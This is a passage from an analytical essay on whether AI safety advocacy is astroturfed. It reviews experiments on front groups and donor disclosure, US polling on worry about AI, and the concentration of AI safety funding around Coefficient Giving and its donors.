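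Pfau and colleagues also found that people resisted front groups better if somebody had warned them beforehand, an effect psychologists call inoculation. The evidence is mixed, however. *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth*, a later study of such warnings, notes that Robertson and colleagues tested the idea in 2010 and found no protection.

The best measurement of lost trust comes from Switzerland, which held a referendum in 2013 on banning large signing bonuses and severance payments for senior executives. Before the vote, a student job agency advertised for students who would open fake email accounts, pose as "critical citizens" and argue against the ban online. The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the main business lobby's campaign, but the lobby denied involvement.

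For *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, Lock and Seele (2017) had some business students at a German university read a story about astroturf lobbying in an imaginary country. Others read a version in which a pro-business student association joined the lobby's campaign. Of the 220 students in the course, 82 gave usable answers. On a seven-point scale, trust in the organisation averaged 2.82 among readers of the astroturf story and 3.58 among the others. The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Readers of the astroturf story also rated the organisation less authentic (3.30 against 3.74), but chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in twenty.

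The students read about the fake accounts as an established fact. Real accusations usually come from an opponent, and the accused group denies them, so they would probably reduce trust less. The honest campaign also scored below the middle of the scale, at 3.58. Business students may be quick to suspect any campaign that defends executives' bonuses.

An exposed front group may also damage honest groups. Walker and Le (2022) argue in *Poisoning the Well* that astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations, which people normally expect to speak for their members. Lock and Seele also found that students who thought such campaigns were common trusted the organisation less, whichever version they had read. That is only a correlation, and cynical people may give negative answers to both questions. But if Walker and Le are right, Acutus and the children's coalition that OpenAI paid for may have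 reduced trust in AI safety groups, which had nothing to do with them.

### A finding of foreign backing

Governments often claim that a foreign power is behind protesters. Chow and Levin tested the effect of this claim in *Muddying the Waters* (2024), surveying 2,563 American adults in August 2020 and 2,664 Canadian adults the following spring.

All participants read a story set in 2025, in which a well-known group, such as Greenpeace or the NAACP, leads about 5,000 people in a protest against an oil pipeline that would pass close to a community's water supply. Two thirds then read that their country's intelligence agencies were either 75 or 100 per cent certain that Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had given the protesters money or training. In the story, the foreign agents aimed to sabotage the country's oil and gas production. The remaining third read that there had been no interference.

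The table adds together the people who agreed strongly and those who agreed somewhat, and does the same for those who disagreed.

| Change caused by the report of interference, in percentage points | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that the government should give in to the protesters | −6.2 | −6.0 |
| Disagree | +5.1 | +5.9 |
| Agree that the police should arrest them | +7.9 | +10.9 |
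| Disagree | −6.4 | −8.6 |

Out of 100 Americans, about six fewer wanted the government to give in and about eight more wanted arrests. These differences are enough to matter in a close dispute, but most people would have given the same answer either way.

The report increased support for arrests most among people who cared about the environment. Chow and Levin compared participants at the 20th and 80th percentiles of environmental concern. Among Americans, support rose by about 4 points in the less concerned group and 12 points in the more concerned one. In Canada it rose by 11 and 14 points. Chow and Levin think that environmentalists felt betrayed by protesters who seemed not to mean what they said. But people who cared little about the environment may already have favoured arrests, leaving fewer to persuade. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

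Doubts about sincerity explain only a small part of the effect. Participants rated how committed the protesters were to their cause, and lower ratings accounted for 15 to 18 per cent of the lost support for concessions and 6 to 9 per cent of the extra support for arrests. Worry about energy supplies explained another 16 per cent of the extra support for arrests among Americans, but none among Canadians. When Canadians explained their answers about arrests in their own words, those who had read about interference tended to write about treason, while the others wrote more about protecting the environment and the right to protest.

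The source, timing and type of help made no clear difference. Help from Norway did as much harm as help from Russia, and help that began after the protests started did as much harm as help that came first. Training did as much harm as money, so people were probably reacting more to secret foreign involvement than to funding.

The damage was also limited to the protesters. The report did not change participants' views on fracking or pipelines in general. If the same is true of AI, a successful accusation would drive away some of a safety group's supporters but would not make people less worried about AI.

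The accusation against AI safety donors such as Moskovitz would probably have a smaller effect than the one in the experiment. The experiment's story cited an intelligence agency's finding, which is more believable than a post by David Sacks, whom many people would recognise as a political opponent of the groups he accuses. The help in the story was secret and meant to sabotage an industry, whereas Coefficient Giving is American and publishes its grants. The comparison group also read that nobody had interfered, which probably made the protesters look better than if the story had not raised the subject. The results are a better guide to how people would react if an official body ever confirmed the claim that China is behind opposition to data centres.

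### A famous donor and an outside critic

Another experiment looked at a rich donor acting openly. In the summer of 2016, researchers showed 591 Americans a news story about a state senator who wanted to tie colleges' funding to results such as graduation rates. One version named the Gates Foundation as the bill's author, another named Complete College America, a much less famous education nonprofit, and a third named no author. Half the participants also read criticism from a university president, who said the bill would hurt the colleges whose students need the most support and push those colleges to lower their standards or reject risky applicants.

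The researchers then asked how effective the policy would be and whether the senator was "bought and paid for by special interests", both on five-point scales. The figures below compare each organisation with the version that named no author. Each shift is the second figure minus the first, calculated before rounding.

| | Gates Foundation | Complete College America |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, without the critic | +0.67 | +0.36 |
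| Effectiveness, with the critic | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Shift | −0.85 | −0.21 |
| "Bought and paid for", without the critic | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| "Bought and paid for", with the critic | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| Shift | +0.45 | +0.30 |

Without a critic, the Gates name helped the bill considerably and did not make the senator look corrupt. With a critic, the benefit disappeared, and people's belief that the senator was bought rose by 0.36 points. That rise is statistically significant, but the −0.19 effect on the bill is too small to distinguish from zero.

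The critic said only that the policy was bad. He never mentioned the Gates Foundation or anyone's money, so readers seem to have become suspicious of the donor on their own. People may therefore see an openly named billionaire as generous until a credible person objects to the proposal, and then as a special interest. AI safety groups can't expect to avoid such objections often, because nearly every rule they propose has well-informed opponents.

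Complete College America seems to have withstood the criticism better, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The main comparisons had only about 70 people in each group. The critic significantly lowered ratings of the Gates bill and not those of the other bill, but the researchers did not test whether the two drops differed. A rough check using the published margins of error suggests that the 0.64-point gap in effectiveness is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The gap on "bought and paid for" is only 0.15 points and could easily be due to chance.

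Even if the difference is real, fame may not explain it. The story called Gates a billionaire and his foundation the largest private charity in the world. It described Complete College America as a group of policy experts whose founder had been a state legislator. Readers could have been reacting to wealth, size or apparent expertise. To isolate fame, researchers would have to compare two equally rich foundations, one well known and one unknown.

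The participants were also younger and better educated than most Americans, and about half were Democrats or leaned that way. They answered in 2016, when Gates was more popular than he is now. The story did not mention that Complete College America had received money from the Gates Foundation. A donor can evidently keep its famous name out of an argument by paying a less famous group to make it, as critics said Open Philanthropy did with the Horizon fellows.

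### Donor lists in political advertising

American elections provide a more direct test of disclosure, because groups with bland names and unknown donors pay for many of the ads. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an unfamiliar group's ad attacking a candidate, then varied what they learned about the group's donors. People who saw the donors' names became more supportive of the attacked candidate. The researchers suggest in the abstract, reproduced on Election Law Blog, that voters discount a group's ad when they know more about the interests behind it.

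The effect of disclosing donors depended on the format. According to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), a plain list of the top five donors and their contributions weakened the ad, but a news article naming the top donors had no apparent effect. A news article reporting that the group kept its donors secret weakened the ad most.

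Disclosing the donors therefore reduced support, but being caught hiding them reduced it more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ad loses 2 points of support if it lists its donors, 4 if a news story reports that they were hidden, and none if nobody notices. A cynical group would then hide its donors whenever the chance of such a story was below one half, because it would lose less support on average. The result is thus only a weak argument for voluntary disclosure. Most groups that hide their donors never become the subject of a news story, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

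A further experiment, published in 2015, compared groups with many small donors to groups with a few large ones. Participants saw a fictional attack ad from either a candidate or an unknown group. The group's ad was more effective than the candidate's when participants did not know who had paid for it, but the two ads were equally effective once participants learned about the donors. Groups with small donors had no advantage over groups with large donors.

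That last result is surprising, since politicians like to boast about their small donors. It also matters for AI safety groups that hope to answer the astroturfing charge by raising money from more people. But the experiment tested an attack ad, and voters may dislike attacks from outside groups regardless of who pays. Having thousands of donors could help a group that claims to speak for the public more than one that only wants to defeat a candidate.

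Other research supports the finding that unknown groups start with an advantage. *Reading the Fine Print*, a journal article on issue advertising, cites three earlier experiments in which such groups were persuasive. It adds that ballot measure campaigns often pick names that sound like a citizens' movement, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". Lesenyie's similarly titled policy brief, *Reading the Fine Print?*, reports that people generally found unknown groups credible and took their advice. When an ad named a sponsor with low credibility, many people rejected the ad's argument.

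Lesenyie concludes that naming major donors helps voters who know little about an issue. This is true if the donor's identity is evidence of the argument's quality. When a cruise line opposes a cruise tax, its interest is a good reason for caution. Naming a donor whom people merely dislike is less useful, because it could lead them to reject a sound argument. In these experiments, any drop in support counts as an effect of disclosure, whether it comes from better judgement or prejudice. To separate the two, researchers could pair sponsors with arguments of known quality and check whether naming the sponsor reduces support for bad arguments more than for good ones.

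### Openness, fame and the number of donors

No single experiment has compared all three factors, so any ranking has to draw on studies with different subjects. Openness has the most support. Students thought less of companies after learning about their front groups, and an attack ad was hurt more by a report that its donors were secret than by one that named them. The protesters in Chow and Levin's experiment also had secret foreign help, but no version tested open foreign help, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the secrecy.

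Fame plausibly ranks second, based on one small study in which it can't be separated from wealth. The evidence is weakest for the number of donors. The 2015 experiment found no benefit from small donors, but it compared them with large donors and did not include a group with a single patron, the case that matters most for AI safety.

| Factor | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Exposed fronts and secret donors lose support | Secrecy nobody notices may cost nothing |
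| Donor's fame | Gates's name helped until a critic spoke | About 70 people per group; fame and wealth went together |
| Number of donors | Small-donor groups did no better than large-donor groups | Attack ads only; no single-donor group |

This ranking is only about public trust. More donors could still help a group survive the loss of its largest one.

Nobody seems to have tested the accusation in the form AI safety groups face, in which a politician or a company says that a group is the creation of a billionaire whose name is already on its website. People might treat this as news or as an ordinary political attack, and they might react differently to hearing it once than to hearing it for three years. Research is also missing on legislators and their staff, the main audience for most of this advocacy. They deal with paid advocates every day, so a donor's name may surprise them less than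 it surprises a student.

Replies are the most useful thing to test next, because an accused group can choose how it responds. It could publish its full donor list, point to members who joined for their own reasons, accuse its critics of having worse funders, or ignore the charge and argue about AI. AI safety groups and their defenders have tried all of these, but there is no experimental evidence on which works best.

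An experiment on whether replying to the accusation changes trust would have to be larger than the Gates study. Suppose a reply changes trust by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, as much as the Gates name raised suspicion, and answers vary about as much as they did in 2016. Researchers would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. To test whether the reply works better for a coalition with many donors than for a coalition with one, they would need four groups of about 280 people each to have the same chance of detecting a 0.36-point difference between the two effects.

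## Whether public worry about AI depends on the donors

David Sacks accused AI safety donors of buying the American public's distrust of AI. In a post on 10 November 2025, reproduced by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he pointed out that 83 per cent of people in China saw AI products and services as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. "This is what those EA [effective altruism] billionaires bought with their propaganda money," he wrote.

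If Sacks is right, polls should show three things:

- Distrust grew as the donors spent more.
- Distrust is highest where the groups they fund have campaigned.
- People worry mainly about extinction and other catastrophes, since the donors mostly paid for warnings about those.

### The survey Sacks used

His figures come from the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024, about a year and a half before his post. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Stanford University's yearly review of AI, reports both figures along with the 2022 results. In 2022, 35 per cent of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. That share had risen by four points by 2024, during the period when the donors were said to be turning the public against AI.

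A defender of Sacks could reply that the share rose more in other countries, by 8 points in Canada and Britain and by 10 in Germany and France. Their average rise was 9 points, about 5 more than in the United States. But even if the donors caused that whole shortfall, it would be only about a ninth of the 44-point gap between the United States and China. The shortfall could also be due to chance, because Ipsos interviewed an average of only about 740 people per country.

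Britain fits Sacks's argument poorly. It has several AI safety groups, and its government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, yet optimism there rose twice as much as in the United States. The Dutch were even less optimistic than the Americans, at 36 per cent. PauseAI began in the Netherlands, but it is a small campaign group founded in 2023 and is unlikely to explain national opinion.

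The Chinese figure is also a poor guide to what Americans would think without the donors. Ipsos's online samples in China over-represent educated people in cities, and some respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

More recent surveys show a similar divide between regions. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup called the exceptions the "Paradox of the Worried West", because people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Wealth or experience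 with AI could explain this without any campaign. But AI safety groups are also concentrated in rich Western countries, so the pattern doesn't rule out their influence.

Worry about AI is widespread in the United States. In all 50 states, more people thought in 2025 that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough than thought it would go too far (41 to 27 per cent nationally), according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*. This is only weak evidence against Sacks, because although the donors' best-known campaigns were in Washington and California, national news carries their warnings everywhere.

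### Before and after ChatGPT

Two American polls began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The American Automobile Association, whose results Capstick includes, asks about self-driving cars, which AI safety donors have hardly campaigned against.

| Year | More concerned than excited about AI | More excited than concerned | Afraid of self-driving cars |
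|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | 54% |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | 55% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 68% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 66% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 61% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | not available |

Americans concerned about AI already outnumbered those excited about it by two to one in 2021. Nearly all the later increase in concern came in 2023. Millions of people first used ChatGPT that year, but the Future of Life Institute also called for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Both groups had money from the donors Sacks blames, and their warnings may have contributed to the increase.

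But fear of self-driving cars rose by almost as much in the same year, which suggests that something besides extinction warnings was making people uneasy about machines. Support for government regulation of AI also grew among American township, city and county policymakers, from 55.7 per cent in 2022 to 73.7 per cent in 2023, according to a study Capstick describes.

The years since 2023 are harder for Sacks to explain. By two separate counts, Open Philanthropy's total AI grants roughly tripled between 2023 and the end of 2025, while Pew's figure for concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. The money might have sustained a worry that would otherwise have faded, but Sacks claimed much more than that.

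Worry about extinction even fell for a while, although the donors were spending more. In April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults told YouGov (2023) that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That November, YouGov found 43 per cent. By late 2024, the figure was 36 per cent in a smaller poll described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*.

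The fear has since returned, but mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Liberals may be reacting to President Trump's support for the AI industry. Critics could answer that the donors pay for reporters at news outlets that liberals read, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

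### What people are worried about

Americans were uneasy about AI by the autumn of 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Republicans, 54 per cent said too fast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random and finds more negative than positive opinions of AI in every one.

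These questions don't cover what people are afraid of. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said he could picture driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He would count towards the 64 per cent whether or not he had heard of superintelligence.

Everyday worries are the more common ones:

- **Jobs.** Nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.
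- **Cheating and schools.** Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a growing number of people thought AI did more harm than good in education.
- **Children.** In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 79 per cent worried about what technology does to children's development and 83 per cent about privacy, but only 41 per cent worried that a technology would end the human race.
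- **Electricity.** Power bills probably explain much of the vote against data centres in November 2026.

The polls therefore mostly support Matthew Adelstein's remark that people's fears differ from the billionaires'. But extinction is no longer a fringe concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent).

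The 73 per cent needs careful reading. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, noted that when asked how "concerned" they are about extinction, some people will answer according to how likely they think it is and others according to how bad it would be. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from that summer about likelihood, in which 27 per cent of voters thought extinction by AI was likely. Only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues.

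Quinnipiac's two 2026 polls, in March and September, also allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Between them, Hugging Face was breached, AI company employees published an open letter, Jacob Coxon resigned, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. The risk of extinction had probably never received so much publicity. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55 to 53 per cent. General distrust of AI, which is what Sacks was complaining about, seems to depend very little on how much people hear about extinction.

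### The researchers' opinions

AI researchers know more than the public and are harder to sway with a video. Alexander relies on a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

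The respondents are largely independent of the donors, because the organisers invited people for their publications, not their opinions. Some surely had grants from Open Philanthropy, but it is unlikely that enough did to produce the majority. The organisers are less independent, since AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, has received money from Open Philanthropy.

Survey organisers choose the wording of questions, which affects the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the previous survey in the series, reports answers to three versions of the extinction question. Depending on the version, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance above 10 per cent. A hostile organiser could have published only the lowest figure and a friendly one only the highest, but even the lowest is a large share of researchers.

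Worried researchers may also have been more willing to fill in the survey. In the journal version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that, say, students or professors were overrepresented, but it can't show whether worried professors answered more often than other professors.

A different survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Their estimates are therefore less informed, but also less likely to come from the literature the donors paid for. Researchers' unease has also lasted. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced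 AI.

### Why polls can't isolate the money

This evidence counts against the claim that donors created Americans' distrust of AI, but it doesn't show that donors had no effect. Researchers can't observe what Americans would think if Open Philanthropy didn't exist, and the same events that frighten the public also prompt donors to give more and journalists to write more. Some of the money also influences the public indirectly, through think tanks and advisers. A person who hears a warning from a senator may not know that a donor was involved, and so couldn't tell a pollster.

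Researchers estimated the effect of Tea Party rallies by comparing places where it rained on the day of the rallies with places where it didn't. A similar comparison could measure the effect of a campaign about AI. A group such as ControlAI could advertise its videos in 50 of 100 similar towns, chosen at random, and pay an independent pollster to survey people in all 100 before and after. That would test only the videos, but it would be better evidence than any national trend.

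### Support for particular laws

AI safety groups often cite public worry about AI as support for their proposals. Someone who fears for her job, however, may want retraining or a tax on automation, which SB 1047 would not have provided, or no new law at all. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development of AI, but voters agreed much less about who should be in charge of it.

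Several of the polls that do ask about rules for AI come from organisations that want them. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, one of the field's five main funders, published *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), and Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published *AI Safety Toplines* (2025).

| Proposal | Pollster or sponsor | Result |
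|---|---|---|
| Required instead of voluntary government review of the most capable models | AIPI | 65% to 22% |
| Proof that systems are safe before release | Demand Progress | 76% to 12% |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | Future of Life Institute | Just under two thirds in favour |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | Quinnipiac University | 86% to 9% |
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | Quinnipiac University | 30%, with 47% for slowing down |

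The university found the most support for safety standards, so advocates can't have invented it. But the Future of Life Institute found about twice as much support for a halt as Quinnipiac did, probably because Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The order of questions can also affect the answers. In Demand Progress's published results, the question about proof of safety comes straight after one that mentions AI developing biological and nuclear weapons and blackmailing its users. If people heard the questions in that order, some of the 76 per cent may have had those examples in mind when they answered.

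Polling on one kind of AI law is also a poor guide to opinion on another. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a finding that 81 per cent of likely voters didn't want Congress to stop states from enforcing their own laws on children's safety and privacy online. That figure isn't evidence that a state law about catastrophic risks from the largest models would be just as popular, though it might be.

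AIPI deserves credit for publishing a result that shows how easily such support can weaken. At first 57 per cent of voters backed a ban on local data centres, but support fell to 38 per cent when AIPI offered standards for AI as an alternative. A fair poll on a bill like SB 1047 would likewise offer voters at least one weaker rule, and would describe what companies would have to do and the likely cost.

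## What AI safety funders have done to be less dominant

Since 2024, Moskovitz, Tuna and their advisers have said they want AI safety to have more funders. A dominant donor can pay for a smaller share of an advocacy coalition or merely become harder to notice, and people on both sides of the dispute tend to confuse the two.

A group that gets $800,000 from one donor and $200,000 from another has an effective number of funders of about 1.5. If the smaller donor raises its gift to $800,000, the number rises to 2. If the larger donor instead sends half its money through a regranting fund, and the group lists the fund as a separate funder, outsiders will calculate 2.8, even though the group depends on its main donor as much as before. Regranting therefore looks like the bigger improvement, but once somebody traces the money, it supports the charge of astroturfing.

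### Good Ventures' decision in June 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding a handful of smaller causes and, by default, take on no new ones. The cuts came to less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants. It said rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. It hoped other donors would give these fields "more diversified bases of funding". Open Philanthropy added that relying so heavily on one funder was "a structural risk".

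Moskovitz then spent hours answering questions online from people in effective altruism, many of whom thought he was protecting his reputation. He said "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He wanted Good Ventures to be "just one of the important donors instead of THE important donor".

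One person suggested that Moskovitz give a large sum to an independent grantmaker and let it take responsibility for its choices. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him it was naive to think critics would accept it. He gave the example of San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't even voted for. In 2019 he and Tuna had made a grant to a group that supported Boudin in later years, and explaining this publicly helped only a little. That gave him good reason to think an intermediary wouldn't protect him from blame, though an independent grantmaker could still have made different choices from his.

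He also refused to explain particular decisions, saying people would use the extra information to attack him. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. He was talking about his reasons, not about hiding grants, and he said the attacks he had in mind came from effective altruists. Critics could still fairly quote the line as a donor choosing to be less transparent.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from building ways for other donors to fund the field. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He had already written, after Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund closed, that he would "love to discover new large x-risk [existential risk] funders".

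The 2024 decision did little to make him less dominant, because it affected a small part of the foundation's giving and Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its grants elsewhere. In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed the decision and became willing to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work, as well as research on whether AI systems deserve moral concern.

### A new name and other people's money

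Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, eight days after David Sacks's post about effective altruist billionaires and their "propaganda money". It announced the change publicly and kept its old name on earlier articles. It had also begun working seriously with other donors in 2024, when twelve partners committed $125 million to reducing lead poisoning. This makes it less likely that it changed its name to escape bad publicity, as the timing might suggest.

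Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had always meant to advise many donors, and had stayed separate from Good Ventures for that reason. It turned its programmes into funds that several donors can join, and set up a partnerships team of ten. Donors who want to choose their own grants can ask for a "menu" that suits their priorities. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the new name marked Coefficient Giving's next stage as "an explicitly multidonor organization".

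Coefficient directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than $200 million in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient's total giving at over $1 billion in 2025, up by more than half from 2024. Other donors' share therefore rose from roughly 15 per cent to roughly 20 per cent.

When the new name came out, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly to global health. Donations to global health don't make AI safety groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

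Meanwhile, AI safety funders' own spending on AI has grown. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update from Coefficient Giving, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Good Ventures still provides most of this money. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff said they expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders.

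Giving more while asking other funders to join in is consistent if you think the danger is urgent. But Coefficient is also creating more of the field. When its staff think an organisation should exist and doesn't, they "consider it part of our jobs to help create it". Critics complain about this kind of top-down creation, and Coefficient is open about doing it. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for technical research. Creating a laboratory matters less than creating a campaign group would, because a laboratory doesn't claim to speak for the public.

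### Matching donors to groups

A month before renaming itself Coefficient Giving, the organisation published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other philanthropists. In it, the organisation admitted that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and said that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants, while a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for such work. This is the best argument for having several funders, because a second donor is most useful when it disagrees with the first.

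The appeal also argued that policy groups do better with "identifiable funding sources that fit their local and political context", such as right-of-centre funders for right-of-centre groups and European funders for European groups. Some grantees agree. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*, a December 2024 post about gaps in Open Philanthropy's funding, reports that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

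By October 2025, Coefficient's staff were advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. This advice could make funding more independent of Coefficient or only make it look that way. One conservative donor might study AI, decide that the danger is serious and pick a group to support, while another might fund whatever Coefficient recommends. Both groups could name a conservative donor on their websites, but Coefficient's staff would have chosen the second one. To judge how independent these donors are, an outsider would need to know how often they turn down Coefficient's recommendations or fund something it rejected.

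Many grantees also limit Good Ventures' money to a minority of their funding. A group that caps Good Ventures' share at 50 per cent can accept one more dollar from it for every dollar raised elsewhere. With a cap of 40 per cent, it can accept about 67 cents. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. These arrangements stop a group from becoming more dependent on Good Ventures, but they allow Good Ventures' funding to grow in proportion to everyone else's.

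Few groups publish the figures needed to compare their dependence before and after. The earlier figures below are rough because they come mostly from *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which gets Coefficient's total giving badly wrong.

| Group | Earlier support from Open Philanthropy | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models | About $1.5 million to its predecessor in 2022 | Relies on other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts |
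| Center for AI Safety | Nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022–23 | No comparable figure |
| Redwood Research | About $25 million in total | More than $70 million recommended over two years |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Less than $34 million over four years | $68 million over three years |

METR is the only group that has clearly become less dependent on Coefficient, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that it still relies on AI companies to let it test their unreleased models. Redwood seems to have become more dependent. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and Coefficient's new support would average about $35 million a year, so other donors would have to give more than that to keep Coefficient's share below half.

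### What the grant lists reveal

Coefficient's published grant records are still among the best answers to the charge of hidden sponsorship, but they are incomplete. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, found 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025, worth about $400 million. It couldn't give a total for Coefficient's unpublished grants. Some grantees may have good reasons for privacy, but without that total, readers can't rule out that the missing grants are the controversial ones.

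Funds with several donors will make grant lists harder to interpret. When Open Philanthropy had one main client, its grant list was nearly a list of what Moskovitz and Tuna paid for. If ten donors put money into a fund, readers can't tell from its grant list whose money reached which group. Coefficient could fix this by publishing each large donor's share of each fund. Otherwise, bringing in new donors will also make Moskovitz and Tuna's funding harder to see, even if nobody intended it.

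### The other funders

The bulletin also estimates what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Some of its figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | 60 | 350 |
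| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funders | Mixed | 19 | 30 |

On these figures, Coefficient's grants more than double, but its share falls from 72 to 56 per cent because other funders' grants grow faster. The effective number of funders rises from about 1.8 to 2.6. Weiss-Blatt's similar numbers aren't comparable with these because they cover many years of giving.

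Much of the improvement depends on two uncertain numbers. The bulletin estimated Longview's $350 million by doubling what Longview appeared to direct in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, and few groups that scrutinise OpenAI would feel independent if they took its foundation's money. Without that foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65 per cent and the effective number of funders about 2.1.

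The bulletin leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which is funded largely by Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with the businessman Frank McCourt and others. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations, but a coalition of that size can still get all its money from one or two wealthy donors.

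Another omission is Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years. If it spent $100 million in 2026, Coefficient's expected share would fall to 53 per cent. Its members' money comes from cars, insurance and eBay, among other things, and has no particular tie to effective altruism. But Humanity AI focuses on subjects such as democracy, jobs and education, so it could make AI policy as a whole less dependent on Moskovitz and still be unwilling to fund a group that campaigns about extinction.

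### Whether more donors means more independence

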